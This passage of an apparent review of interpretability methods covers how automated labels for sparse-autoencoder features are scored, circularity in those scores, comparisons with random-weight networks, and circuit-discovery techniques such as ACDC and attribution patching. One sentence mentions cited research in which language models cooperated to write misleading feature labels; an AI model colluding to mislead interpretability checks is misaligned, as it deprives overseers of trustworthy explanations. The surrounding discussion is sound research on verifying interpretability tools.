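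A value of 1 means that every feature keeps its score, and the researchers count anything below 0.5 as poor. When they drew new random passages from the same corpus, no method had a value above 0.35 on either of the two models they studied, and simulation's was around zero. The ten features with the best simulation scores in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another no more than random picks would. Fuzzing, which had come closest to human ratings in Paulo and colleagues' comparison, was also unstable when the researchers only reworded the labels.

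Averages over many features were more stable. The average detection score, for example, ranged only from 0.655 to 0.688 across four corpora. A low ICC between corpora can also reflect a real difference, since a feature may behave differently on computer code. Larger samples might give steadier results, as these had only 320,000 tokens per corpus, compared with Paulo and colleagues' 10 million. But for now, a single label's score from a single run is weak evidence about that label.

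A label's score may not even be evidence that the judge used the label. Chen studied fuzzing results for 500 features of GPT-2 small on Neuronpedia, where the software marks more tokens in incorrectly marked examples (3.6 on average) than in correctly marked ones (1.9). A rule based only on the number of marks, and given how many the incorrectly marked examples have, scored 97% when both kinds of example were weighted equally, compared with 84% for the language models that had read the labels.

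The judges do not seem to have relied on this clue. When Chen rebuilt the examples without it, the counting rule's accuracy fell to chance, but a Llama judge's accuracy barely changed. In a separate test on new passages, simulations by a commercial model called Jev had a correlation of 0.33 with the real activations when given the right labels, and 0.01 when given shuffled ones. This comparison takes little work and shows directly whether the label made a difference.

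### Three kinds of circularity

Automatic scoring is supposed to provide an independent check on labels, and it can fail to do so in at least three ways.

The explainer may share tendencies with the model that tests its label, which is why Oikarinen and Weng objected to using one model for both. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used Llama 3.1 70B both as one of its explainers and as the judge, and argued that yes-or-no questions give a judge less room to favour its own labels. This is partly right, because the network's activations determine the correct answers, but the judge still has to interpret the label. One of GPT-4's labels, quoted by Huang and colleagues, was "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods". If the neuron is active only on periods, a judge with the same tendencies as the explainer may take the label to mean periods alone and get every answer right, while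 a human reader expects the neuron to respond to question marks too. The score would then show that two copies of a model interpret the label the same way. Kim and colleagues also cite research in which language models cooperated to produce misleading labels.

A simple precaution is to have one model write the labels and a different model test them. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a Qwen model and a Mistral model each write labels and test the other's. This prevents a model from grading its own labels, although models trained on similar text may still share tendencies.

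Circularity also arises when researchers test a label on the same kind of passages that suggested it. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* gives the example of a feature that is active on "Tom", but only after "Hello". If "Tom" appears in the corpus only after "Hello", the explainer will probably write "the word 'Tom'", and the label will get a perfect score. Testing on passages that the explainer has not seen will not lower the score, because "Tom" always follows "Hello" in those passages too.

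The same thing can happen within one corpus if both steps use only the strongest activations. For one of Paulo and colleagues' features, an explainer given only the passages with the strongest activations produced a label about buffers, things that separate or protect. An explainer given passages from the whole activation range produced a label that also covered "buff" and the television character Buffy. On a detection test across that range, the first label scored 0.74 and the second 0.93. A test using only the strongest activations would not have revealed most of the first label's omissions.

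The third kind of circularity appears when machine-written labels are treated as the correct answers for another system. Li and colleagues used Neuronpedia's labels both to train their self-explaining model and to grade it. They then examined 100 of the model's answers that the judge had graded zero. They attributed 43.5% to poor original labels, 11% to mistakes by the judge, 18% to features so rarely active that there was little evidence to interpret, and only about 27% to plain errors by the trained model. One feature was active on phrases such as "rather than", and the trained model described it as marking comparisons or contrasts. The judge counted this as wrong because Neuronpedia's label described technical terms related to computation.

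Li and colleagues conclude that automatic grading may underestimate their model. That is plausible, but they examined only the answers graded zero. If the model had learned to repeat Neuronpedia's mistakes, the judge would have given those answers high grades, and the analysis would have missed them. The poor labels in the answer key could therefore have raised the model's grade as well as lowered it.

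Li and colleagues' simulation scores should be more independent, but the researchers trained the simulator on Neuronpedia's labels too. If those labels habitually use a phrase in a misleading way, both the simulator and the model whose labels it scores may have learned that usage. The real activations limit this effect, since a label that predicts them badly will still score badly.

### Ways out of the circle

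The most direct remedy for a biased set of passages is to look for passages on which the label is likely to fail. A researcher who wants to know whether the feature for "Tom" depends on "Hello" can write "Goodbye Tom" and run it through the network. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* includes an automatic version of this in its test. Besides random passages, the judge gets passages that activate a feature with a similar direction but not the feature being tested. Even a vague label such as "words about medicine" lets the judge exclude a random passage about gardening, but a passage that activates a neighbouring medical feature is much harder to exclude. Paulo and colleagues recommend developing such tests because random passages will catch fewer mistakes as SAEs grow and their features become more specific.

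Causal tests have the network's behaviour as their evidence. Paulo and colleagues propose an intervention score, in which a language model reads text $g$ that the network wrote normally and text $i$ that it wrote while the researchers altered the feature's activation. The score is the average increase in how probable the label $z$ seems:

$$S=\mathbb{E}\left[\log p(z\mid i)\right]-\mathbb{E}\left[\log p(z\mid g)\right]$$

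Researchers have to compare interventions of equal strength, because a strong enough one can make the network repeat the same words regardless of the prompt, and such text is easy to describe. One feature made the network produce words about reputation, although no simple description fitted the text that activated the feature. Across features, intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores, so a causal test cannot replace a test on passages.

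Kim and colleagues' system, DECODE, looks for agreement among explainers. It collects labels for each feature from Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and groups phrases with similar meanings. If each model writes one phrase, the consensus score is 1 when all three agree and 1/3 when only two do. The idea comes from qualitative research, where several people often categorise the same interviews independently and then compare results.

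Kim and colleagues acknowledge that agreement among models may only reflect a shared bias. If three models have learned from much the same text and see passages in which "Tom" always follows "Hello", they may well all answer "Tom". DECODE therefore also displays scores and the passages, and leaves the final judgment to a person.

Three experts used it to sort 16,384 features of Gemma 2 9B into five categories, including "well explained" and "noisy activation", meaning that the passages have no pattern to describe. Each expert made 138 to 168 judgments by hand, and a classifier extended them to the other features. Kim and colleagues compared the results with a reference set of 233 features that one of the researchers had labelled with help from Claude Opus 4.8. The average F1 across the five categories was 0.36 for sorting by scores alone, 0.37 to 0.41 for the individual experts, and 0.62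 for the three experts combined.

Most of the jump to 0.62 came from replacing the classifier's guesses with human judgments rather than from consensus. The reference set contains only features that at least one expert had examined by hand, so combining the experts replaced many of those guesses, for a net gain of 158 correct labels over the three separate sessions. Majority voting added nine. The experts' own judgments, without the classifier, had already scored between 0.60 and 0.65.

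The study provides better evidence for human review than for consensus. Sorting by scores alone identified only 10% of the noisy features and classed 58% of them as well explained. With the experts' judgments, DECODE identified between 67% and 87%. These figures depend on one researcher's view of what counts as noise, but the difference is large. The displayed consensus also influenced one of the experts checking it. This expert read the grouped phrases before the passages, saw "missing", found few matches and rejected the labels. The expert later noticed that the passages expressed the idea in other ways, such as "citation omitted", and reversed the decision, and did the same on two other features. The two experts who read the passages first did not have this problem.

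Chomsky avoided the circularity between phonemes and morphemes by proposing each set independently. For labels, this means that neither the label nor the evidence for it should be derived from the other. An answer key written by an older explainer fails this condition if the new system has learned from the same key. The explainers in DECODE partly meet this condition, because each writes its label without seeing the others. But Chomsky used independence to obtain candidates, which he then compared by the grammars they led to. He did not test candidates by whether they agreed, so a label that three explainers agree on is still only a candidate.

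Adversarial passages and causal tests come closest to meeting the condition. Researchers may use the label to choose what to test, as Huang and colleagues did when they collected strings that fitted each label, but the label has no effect on whether the neuron responds to "2001". Their weakness is that somebody has to decide what the label predicts. More than 30% of the labels in the original release contain the phrase "related to", and Huang and colleagues ask whether "pizza and related food items" includes all Italian food, only the ingredients of pizza, or both. If the neuron doesn't respond to "lasagna", the label is wrong on the first reading but not on the second.

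Huang and colleagues suggest writing explanations in a programming language instead. A regular expression that matches "Tom" after "Hello" makes the same predictions no matter who reads it, so it can be checked against the activations without a judge. This works well for features that depend on spelling or particular words. But nobody can write a short search pattern for informal French or a polite refusal, so labels for features like these will still need a reader.

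## Whether the labelled units belong to the network

An SAE feature, like a neuron, can have an accurate label even if the network does not use it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) describes an SAE that had 593 features in the area around a single direction in a network's activations. The activations varied most along this direction, so the SAE needed features there to copy them accurately. But when researchers replaced the value along this direction with its value on other text, at positions after the first token, the network's output barely changed. An explainer could write accurate labels for all 593 features, and testing those labels on passages would not reveal how little the direction affected the output.

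### How training produces the features

Researchers choose a layer, run a large amount of text through the network and record the layer's activations. They then train an SAE, which starts out as random numbers. Each feature has two directions. The decoder direction $d_i$ is what the feature adds to the copy, and the encoder direction $e_i$ determines when the feature is active:

$$f_i(x)=\max(0,\;e_i\cdot x+c_i)$$

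The constant $c_i$ acts as a threshold. Training adjusts these numbers to reduce the loss, which is the copying error plus $\lambda$ times the features' total activity. The loss does not measure what the network later does with $x$ or whether a person could understand a feature. Researchers hope that if a few features at a time can copy $x$ accurately, they will also be features that the network uses and people can understand.

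Newer designs control sparsity in other ways. A TopK SAE keeps only the $k$ largest values of $f_i$ on each token. BatchTopK limits the average number kept per token across a batch, and JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature. A Matryoshka SAE contains smaller SAEs inside larger ones, and each SAE has to reconstruct the activations by itself.

A person chooses the layer, the text, the number of features and how many can be active at once. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, and Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, both compared ordinary SAEs with randomised versions, but the two teams chose quite different settings.

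| Setting | Heap and colleagues | Korznikov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Features per SAE | 64 times the layer's width | 32 times the layer's width |
| Active on each token | 32 | 80 to 320 on average |
| Layers | From every layer in small models to every fourth in the largest | Two layers of Gemma 2 2B and one of Llama 3 8B |
| Training text | 100 million tokens | 500 million tokens |

The number of features is therefore not a finding about the network. Shi and colleagues report a test on artificial data made up of just two clusters of points. A dictionary of 1,000 random directions had a lower loss than the best possible pair of directions over a wide range of values of $\lambda$.

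The loss can also favour a feature that is inactive on some words where it should be active. Suppose a network has one direction for words that begin with S and another for the word "short". If an SAE has a feature for each, both are active on "short", and the total penalty is $2\lambda$ if each has a value of 1. The SAE could instead add the S direction to the decoder direction for "short" and leave the S feature inactive on that word. The reconstruction would be just as good, and the penalty would fall to $\lambda$. (If the SAE has to keep all its decoder directions at length 1, the penalty falls to about $1.4\lambda$.) Researchers call this absorption, and they have found an S feature in Gemma 2 2B that is inactive on "short" while another feature carries the information about the first letter. A linguist who listed "took" as a single morpheme would similarly leave the past tense morpheme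 out of a word that should contain it.

### Networks with random weights

If label scores show that an SAE has found what a network learned, they should be low for a network that has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues tested this on Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with three randomised versions. The first was the model before training. In the second, they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers that had the same mean and variance. In the third, they did the same but kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token when it enters the network.

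They trained a separate SAE on every version and sampled 100 features from each. Llama 3.1 70B wrote the labels and then judged them by fuzzing. The score was the probability that the judge would rank a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5. For Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and randomised networks overlapped. For the smallest model, the randomised versions did worse relative to the trained one.

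A further control shows that the pipeline does not give high scores to everything. Heap and colleagues took the trained network and replaced each token's embedding with fresh random noise every time the token occurred. Scores fell to near chance because the activations had no consistent relation to the text for a label to describe. Activations in a network with random weights do have such a relation, since the token "papers" enters the network as the same list of numbers every time.

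One feature of an untrained Pythia model was active on "papers", and its label described that word and its usual contexts. The label is correct, but it reflects the text and the way tokens enter the network, since the model had not yet learned anything. Harris distinguished structure in the recorded data from structure in the speakers, and this feature is real only in the first sense.

Heap and colleagues suggest that a random network may preserve more than the identity of single words. Suppose the input $x$ is a sum of a few directions from a large set, written $x=Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are the directions and most entries of $z$ are zero. If a layer multiplies the input by a random matrix $W$, the result is

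$$Wx=W(Dz)=(WD)z$$

The directions have changed from $D$ to $WD$, but the same few entries of $z$ are active, so an SAE could still find them. Real layers also contain nonlinear steps. In small experiments, random networks with such steps preserved this structure and sometimes seemed to increase it. An SAE trained on a random network may therefore describe that network correctly, but the resulting features are not evidence of learning.

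Reading the labels might not prevent this mistake. In one of the randomised networks, the strongest examples for a feature were Starkville, a company called Stark Raving Solutions, and Tony Stark. These have only the token "Stark" in common, but the explainer's label was about people or entities with authority over something. Someone who saw only the label might conclude that the network had an abstract concept of authority.

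Heap and colleagues did find a measure that separated the networks, based on how widely a feature's activation spreads over different tokens. If $p_t$ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token $t$ in its strongest passages, the entropy is

$$H=-\sum_t p_t\log p_t$$

A feature's entropy, in bits, is 0 if it is active only on "papers" and 3 if it is equally active on eight different tokens. Entropy rose from the early layers to the later ones in the trained networks, but it was generally lower in the randomised networks and did not rise in this way. The noise control had the highest entropy of all, so high entropy alone is not a sign of learning. But when Heap and colleagues plotted entropy against label scores for Pythia-6.9B, only the trained network had features that were both spread over many tokens and well described by their labels.

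This result helps explain why an earlier comparison had a different outcome. In 2023, Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic found that label scores distinguished a trained one-layer network from a random one. Many features of the random network responded to single tokens, and the researchers could not find a sensible interpretation for the others. An average label score is a poor measure of learning if a large share of the features respond to single tokens, since those are the easiest to label.

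The difference between trained and random networks is clearer in chess. Shi and colleagues describe SAEs trained on a network that had learned to continue written records of games. The researchers checked how well individual features identified facts about the board, such as which piece was on a square. The best SAEs scored 0.48, compared with 0.11 for SAEs trained on a random network. A list of moves doesn't give the positions of all the pieces, so a network has to work them out, and a random network can't simply pass them along from the input. But classifiers trained specifically to find these facts in the trained network scored 0.98, so the SAEs missed much of the information about the board that the network contained.

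### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network and randomised part of the SAE instead. In the "frozen decoder" version, they fixed the decoder directions at their random starting values and trained the rest of the SAE. In the "soft-frozen" version, they let each decoder direction move only if its cosine similarity to its starting direction stayed at 0.8 or above. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.) In the "frozen encoder" version, they fixed the encoder directions at random values and trained the rest.

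They compared these versions with fully trained SAEs on several tests. Label scores came from a detection test on 100 passages. In probing, researchers pick the single feature that best predicts a fact about a text, such as its language, and measure its accuracy. In editing, they transfer feature values from one word to another, such as from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The network should then place Paris in Japan but still output French as the language spoken there.

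In the published summary, the randomised versions score 0.87 on labels against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. The detailed results for one BatchTopK SAE show that the probing and editing comparisons use different randomised versions.

| Version | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
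| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No single randomised version matched the trained SAE on every measure. The label scores also need careful interpretation, because a label describes when a feature is active, which depends on the encoder. In two of the three versions, the encoder was trained. With a random encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7.

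The soft-frozen version is also less random than it sounds. In a layer with 2,304 neurons, two random directions usually have a cosine similarity of around 0.02. A decoder direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still reach 0.6 with some other direction, which leaves a lot of room for learning. Korznikov and colleagues also tried stricter limits. At 0.95, a decoder direction can reach at most about 0.31, yet the scores fell only to 0.64 on probing and 0.68 on editing. Most of the performance therefore survives when the SAE can hardly move its decoder directions, which is a serious problem for anyone who takes these scores as proof that the directions are right.

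Some of the remaining gaps may be noise. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, repeated the tests with different random seeds on an SAE for the same layer of Gemma 2 2B. Two label scores had to differ by about 0.016 to exceed the noise, and two single-feature probing scores by 0.035, so the gap of 0.03 in label scores is probably real, but the gap of 0.03 in probing may not be. These thresholds don't account for differences between SAEs trained from different random starts. When Korznikov and colleagues repeated the training three times, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

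Other tests separate learned directions from random ones more clearly. Shi and colleagues report an experiment on the Mary and John task that tested whether changing a few SAE features had the same effect as patching in the whole activation from a sentence with different names. SAEs with frozen random decoder directions did markedly worse than trained ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) compares a trained SAE with a random dictionary of the same size and sparsity at finding matching items in fields such as formal mathematics and programming. The trained SAE did better in 16 of 17 comparisons, and the researchers had decided in advance what would count as success. The random dictionary was a weaker baseline than those of Korznikov and colleagues, since none of it was trained and 11% of its features were never active on a sample of text.

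A trained SAE may still be unnecessary for some purposes. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) describes a dictionary built, without any training or text, from the matrix that a network uses to score the next word. In probes that used one feature, this dictionary scored 0.84 and an SAE scored 0.89. With 50 features, the two scored the same. The dictionary comes from weights that the network learned, so it isn't random. These results suggest that SAE training adds little on this test, but they don't show whether the features belong to the network.

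### Recovering features that are known in advance

Nobody has a list of the true features of a language model, so Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from features they had chosen themselves. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation by adding about 20 of them with varying strengths. The SAEs also had 3,200 features, with a target of 20 active at a time. These two settings therefore matched the data, which researchers can't ensure with a real network. They counted a true feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with some decoder direction was above 0.8.

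They measured the quality of the copy by the variance explained:

$$1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert x-\bar{x}\rVert^2}$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is the SAE's copy and $\bar{x}$ is the average activation, so a perfect copy scores 1 and always guessing the average scores 0. When some features were much more common than others, as they seem to be in language, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. But TopK recovered 43% of the true features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

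An accurate reconstruction is weak evidence that an SAE has found the right directions, because different directions can produce the same point. A place 3 km east and 4 km north of a town is also 5 km away along a single diagonal. If "east" and "north" are the true features, an SAE that uses the diagonal still reconstructs the point perfectly, and it needs only one active feature instead of two.

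In a simpler version of the experiment, where every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200 but explained about 67% of the variance. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit on the number of active features. They found no similar advantage on real activations, where randomised versions of TopK were competitive with the trained one. The artificial features were also independent of one another, unlike those a network would need for language. The experiment shows that an SAE can explain most of the variance while missing most of the features, but the 7 to 9% recovery rate is not an estimate of the share that SAEs recover from GPT-2 or Gemma.

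Researchers can also use known features to check the tests themselves, as Chomsky wanted linguists to check their measures on languages with known grammars. Chanin built an artificial "oracle" SAE with 4,096 true features and their exact activations. One established test measures how well deleting a few features removes a misleading association, such as one between being a doctor and being male. Shi and colleagues note that this test, at its usual setting, ranked the oracle below 11 of 35 trained SAEs. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using it. Researchers can't check label scores this way, because an artificial direction has no meaning in English for a label to describe.

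### Procedures that always return something

A null model shows that Harris's successor count has a similar weakness. Suppose we scramble the letters of each word in the list used earlier to destroy any morphemes. "Beatable" might become "ealtbeab" and "readable" might become "ealrdabe". If no other string begins with "ea", one letter can follow "ea", two can follow "eal", and one can follow either "ealt" or "ealr". The count peaks after "eal", so the procedure cuts there and returns "eal" as a unit, although the two strings share those letters only by chance. A linguist could scramble the list many times and count the boundaries each time. If the real words produced no more boundaries than the scrambled ones, the number of boundaries would be no evidence for morphemes.

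The successor count can fail to find a boundary, as it did when run forwards through "fixable", but an SAE with 24,576 features returns 24,576 directions for any network, trained or not. Some may never be active, but the researcher still gets a dictionary, and the explainer will label any feature it is given passages for. So neither the existence of the features nor the fluency of their labels can show that the units are real.

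*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for null models throughout the field. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found areas of the salmon's brain that appeared to respond to human emotions. A routine statistical correction would have removed this false result. Such a correction is not enough for neural networks, because an effect can be far too large to be a statistical accident and still appear in a network with random weights, where it has nothing to do with training. Researchers therefore need to compare the effect in a trained network with the same effect in a randomised one.

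Harris checked his segments by looking for them elsewhere in the language, and "eal" would probably fail that check. SAE researchers can run a similar check by training a second SAE from a different random start and looking for the same features. In one pair of small SAEs described by Shi and colleagues, 94% of the features in the first had a close counterpart in the second, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Most of the features therefore probably weren't accidents of the random start. This doesn't show that the network uses them, because the feature for "papers" might well reappear in a second SAE trained on the same random network.

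The linguists could also ask listeners whether exchanging one sound for another made a different word. For a network, the closest equivalent is to change a feature and see whether the output changes as the feature's label predicts. The Mary and John experiment shows that such a test can distinguish trained SAEs from randomised ones. But interventions also need to be compared with null models, because the soft-frozen SAE did as well as the fully trained one when Korznikov and colleagues used it to make a model place Paris in Japan.

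## How circuits are found automatically

Once researchers have settled on the parts of a network, they still have to find out which ones work together to produce a behaviour. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 connections among the attention heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small. MLPs are blocks that process the activations at each word separately. The connections have $2^{32{,}491}$ possible subsets, a number with 9,781 digits. Nobody can test every subset, but a computer can test the connections one at a time.

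### Working backwards from the output

In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues automated these tests with an algorithm called ACDC. It needs a clean prompt, on which the network shows the behaviour, and a corrupted prompt, on which it doesn't. For the Mary and John sentence, Hanna and colleagues change the second "John" to a third name, such as "Sally", which makes "Mary" and "John" about equally likely as the next word.

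ACDC runs the network on the corrupted prompt and saves the value on every connection. It then turns to the clean prompt and starts at the output. It replaces the value on one incoming connection with the saved value and measures how far the network's predictions have moved. If the movement is below a threshold, the corrupted value stays in place for the rest of the search, which amounts to removing the connection. Otherwise ACDC restores the connection. It then moves back to an earlier part, tests the connections into that one, and continues until it reaches the input. The rule for dropping a connection is

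$$D(G\,\Vert\,H_{\text{without}})-D(G\,\Vert\,H)<\tau$$

where $G$ is the intact network, $H$ is what remains of it at that point, and $\tau$ is the threshold. $D$ is the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical and grows as they differ.

Suppose head P copies a name into the prediction, an earlier head Q detects that a name has occurred twice, and R is an MLP. The search might go as follows, using invented numbers and a threshold of 0.05.

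| Connection | $D$ before | $D$ after | Increase | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R → output | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | Drop |
| P → output | 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.69 | Keep |
| Q → output | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.02 | Drop |
| Q → P | 0.03 | 0.55 | 0.52 | Keep |

The result is a chain from Q to P to the output. With a threshold of 0.015, ACDC would also have kept the direct connection from Q to the output, and with 0.6 it would have kept only the connection from P. The two dropped connections together add 0.03 to the divergence. In a real network, removing thousands of connections could add up to a large error, even if each removal passes the test, so researchers also have to check the whole finished circuit.

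The order of the tests can also affect which heads ACDC keeps. If two heads copy the name and either is enough, ACDC drops whichever it tests first and then keeps the other. Conmy and colleagues report one case in which the order changed their results.

ACDC did very well on a task in which GPT-2 small continues "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. It kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, and researchers working by hand had already identified every one of them. On the Mary and John task, it missed some heads that make the right answer less likely. If the metric is Mary's lead over John, removing such a head improves the score, so the search removes it. With KL divergence, ACDC found these heads only at very small thresholds. A circuit without these heads can score higher than the network it is supposed to describe, as the two circuits that outscored GPT-2 did.

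### Estimating every effect at once

ACDC has to run the network again for every connection, which is too slow when a large network is divided into small parts. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, it has 2.7 billion neuron activations, and testing them all at ten runs a second would take over eight years.

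Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, proposed a shortcut called attribution patching. Let $a$ be an activation on the clean prompt, $a'$ its value on the corrupted one, and $M$ the metric, such as Mary's lead. The gradient $\nabla_a M$ is the rate at which $M$ changes when $a$ changes slightly. The estimated effect of patching is

$$\hat\Delta=(a'-a)\cdot\nabla_a M$$

If an activation falls from 2 to 0.5 and the gradient is 0.8, the estimated fall in Mary's lead is 1.2. One run on each prompt gives all the activations, and one backward pass, the calculation used in training, gives all the gradients, so the number of runs doesn't depend on the number of connections.

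*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) ranked connections by the size of these estimates and kept the top ones. On two of three tasks, this recovered human-found circuits better than ACDC did. But the individual estimates were poor. In a small model where the researchers also measured the real effects by patching, the estimates accounted for only 27% of the variation in those effects.

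One reason is that the method treats a curve as a straight line. An attention weight follows an S-shaped curve as one of its inputs changes. Suppose the input is 6 on the clean prompt and −2 on the corrupted one. The weight falls from 0.998 to 0.119, a change of −0.88. But the curve is almost flat at 6, with a gradient of 0.0025, so the method estimates a change of −8 × 0.0025, or −0.02. An important connection would rank near the bottom.

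Integrated gradients reduce this error by averaging the gradient at several points along the way. In the example, the gradients at −0.4, 1.2, 2.8, 4.4 and 6 average 0.097, which gives an estimate of −0.78. Hanna and colleagues use this idea in a method called EAP-IG. They feed the network blends of the two prompts, mixing the numbers that represent "John" and "Sally", and estimate the effect as

$$(a'-a)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\nabla_a M\!\left(x'+\tfrac{k}{m}(x-x')\right)$$

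where $x$ and $x'$ are the clean and corrupted inputs. They found five steps sufficient. The blends also make it possible to use KL divergence as the metric. On the clean prompt, the divergence of the intact network from itself is zero, its lowest possible value, so every gradient is zero and plain attribution patching would rate every connection as useless.

They tested the resulting circuits for faithfulness, the share of the behaviour that remains when every connection outside the circuit carries its corrupted value. If Mary's lead is 3.5 in the intact network and 0 on the corrupted prompt, a circuit with a lead of 2.1 scores 0.6. On sentences such as "The keys on the cabinet", where the next word should be a plural verb, plain attribution patching gave completely unfaithful circuits at sizes below 1,000 connections, because it underestimated the essential connection from the input to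 the first MLP. EAP-IG avoided this mistake. But on the Mary and John task, both methods levelled off at about 0.6, while circuits based on real patching soon passed 0.8.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, still describe EAP-IG as the state of the art. They improve on it by weighting each step's gradient by how far the activation moves in that step, since activations can change much more in some steps than in others.

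Most of the error in attribution patching comes from later parts of the network and not from the part being patched, according to Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*. One head in GPT-2 small, known for detecting repeated words, ranks seventh by real patching on the Mary and John task. Attribution patching underestimates its effect by a factor of 4.4 and puts it 27th. Zhang and Wang add a second term to the estimate, which measures how the gradient itself changes:

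$$\hat\Delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^{\mathsf T}H\delta,\qquad \delta=a'-a$$

Here $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $M$. For large changes, they apply the correction in several small steps. The table gives the average error for the five most important heads, as a percentage of the range of real effects. The integrated gradients here are a slower version that treats each head separately and would take about 25 GPU-days per task on the largest models.

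| Model and task | Attribution patching | Integrated gradients | Correction in five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Mary and John | 18.1 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Mary and John | 19.8 | Not run | 3.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 40.6 | 40.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | Not run | 48.7 |

The correction works well for names but barely helps with factual recall, where the errors remain about half as large as the whole range. Kramár and colleagues recommend using the estimates only to choose candidates, then patching the top ones to measure their actual effects. This removes parts that the estimate overrated but can miss parts that it underrated. To look for those, they patch random groups of the remaining parts and calculate how large an effect they could still have missed.

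They describe a second way the estimate can miss an important part. A head might raise Mary's lead by 5.0 directly and lower it by 4.5 through its influence on later heads, for a real effect of 0.5. If the estimate exaggerates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 0.05.

### Attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, avoid part of this problem by studying a substitute for the network in which effects add up. Their method, developed at Anthropic, gets its replacement features from a transcoder, which resembles an SAE but predicts an MLP's output from its input, so it can replace the MLP. In the version they prefer, a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

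With the MLPs of an 18-layer model replaced in this way, the substitute chose the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. (The researchers had left out prompts on which the original was wrong or more than 80% confident.) Since this is not accurate enough for explaining a particular answer, they make a further adjustment for each prompt. They add "error nodes" that supply whatever the features fail to reproduce, and they freeze the attention patterns at their values in the original run. The effect of feature $s$ on a later feature $t$ is then

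$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

so a feature with an activation of 3 and a connection weight of 0.5 adds 1.5 to the input of the next. An attribution graph is the network of these effects for one prompt.

The adjusted substitute gives exactly the same output as the original only because the error nodes make up the difference, so the match is no evidence that the original works the same way. To test that, Ameisen and colleagues change features in the original network. For the prompt "36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku showed one path computing the last digit and others computing the approximate size of the sum. When the researchers reversed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The size was still about right, and the last digit was what 9 + 9 would give. By the same reasoning, reversing the features for the 9 should have given 92, but the model answered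 91. The model seems to use separate paths, but this explanation of the exact digits may be wrong.

A graph can have millions of connections. Automatic pruning typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour, but the pruned graph can still have tens of thousands of connections. The researchers then labelled features and grouped related ones by hand. They sometimes started from automatic labels but found human ones more reliable, and no automatic grouping was good enough.

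Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph shows what information moved from one word to another but not why the network moved it. This is a serious omission for the Mary and John sentence, since the known circuit consists of attention heads. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) later added an explanation of attention patterns to the graphs.

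Attribution graphs are now in use outside the group that invented them. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a public library, and Neuronpedia reports that several groups, including EleutherAI, have built their own versions. In the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic lists the graphs among the interpretability methods it experimented with as practical tools while assessing the model's alignment.

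### What a proof covers

The methods above test a circuit on a finite set of prompts. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) use software that can prove statements about every input in a continuous region. Their first guarantee is that the circuit's output stays within a fixed tolerance of the network's for all inputs within a small distance of the chosen examples. The second holds the input fixed and covers patching the parts outside the circuit with any set of values they can take on a given region of inputs.

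They applied this to small image classifiers that recognise handwritten digits, everyday objects and traffic signs, or help guide an aircraft on a taxiway. Circuits found by testing sample inputs met the first guarantee in only 9.5% to 46.5% of cases. The proof-based search met it every time with circuits of similar size, but it took three to fifty minutes on average, while sampling took less than a second. Nobody has such proofs for a network like GPT-2, because the software can't yet handle state-of-the-art models.

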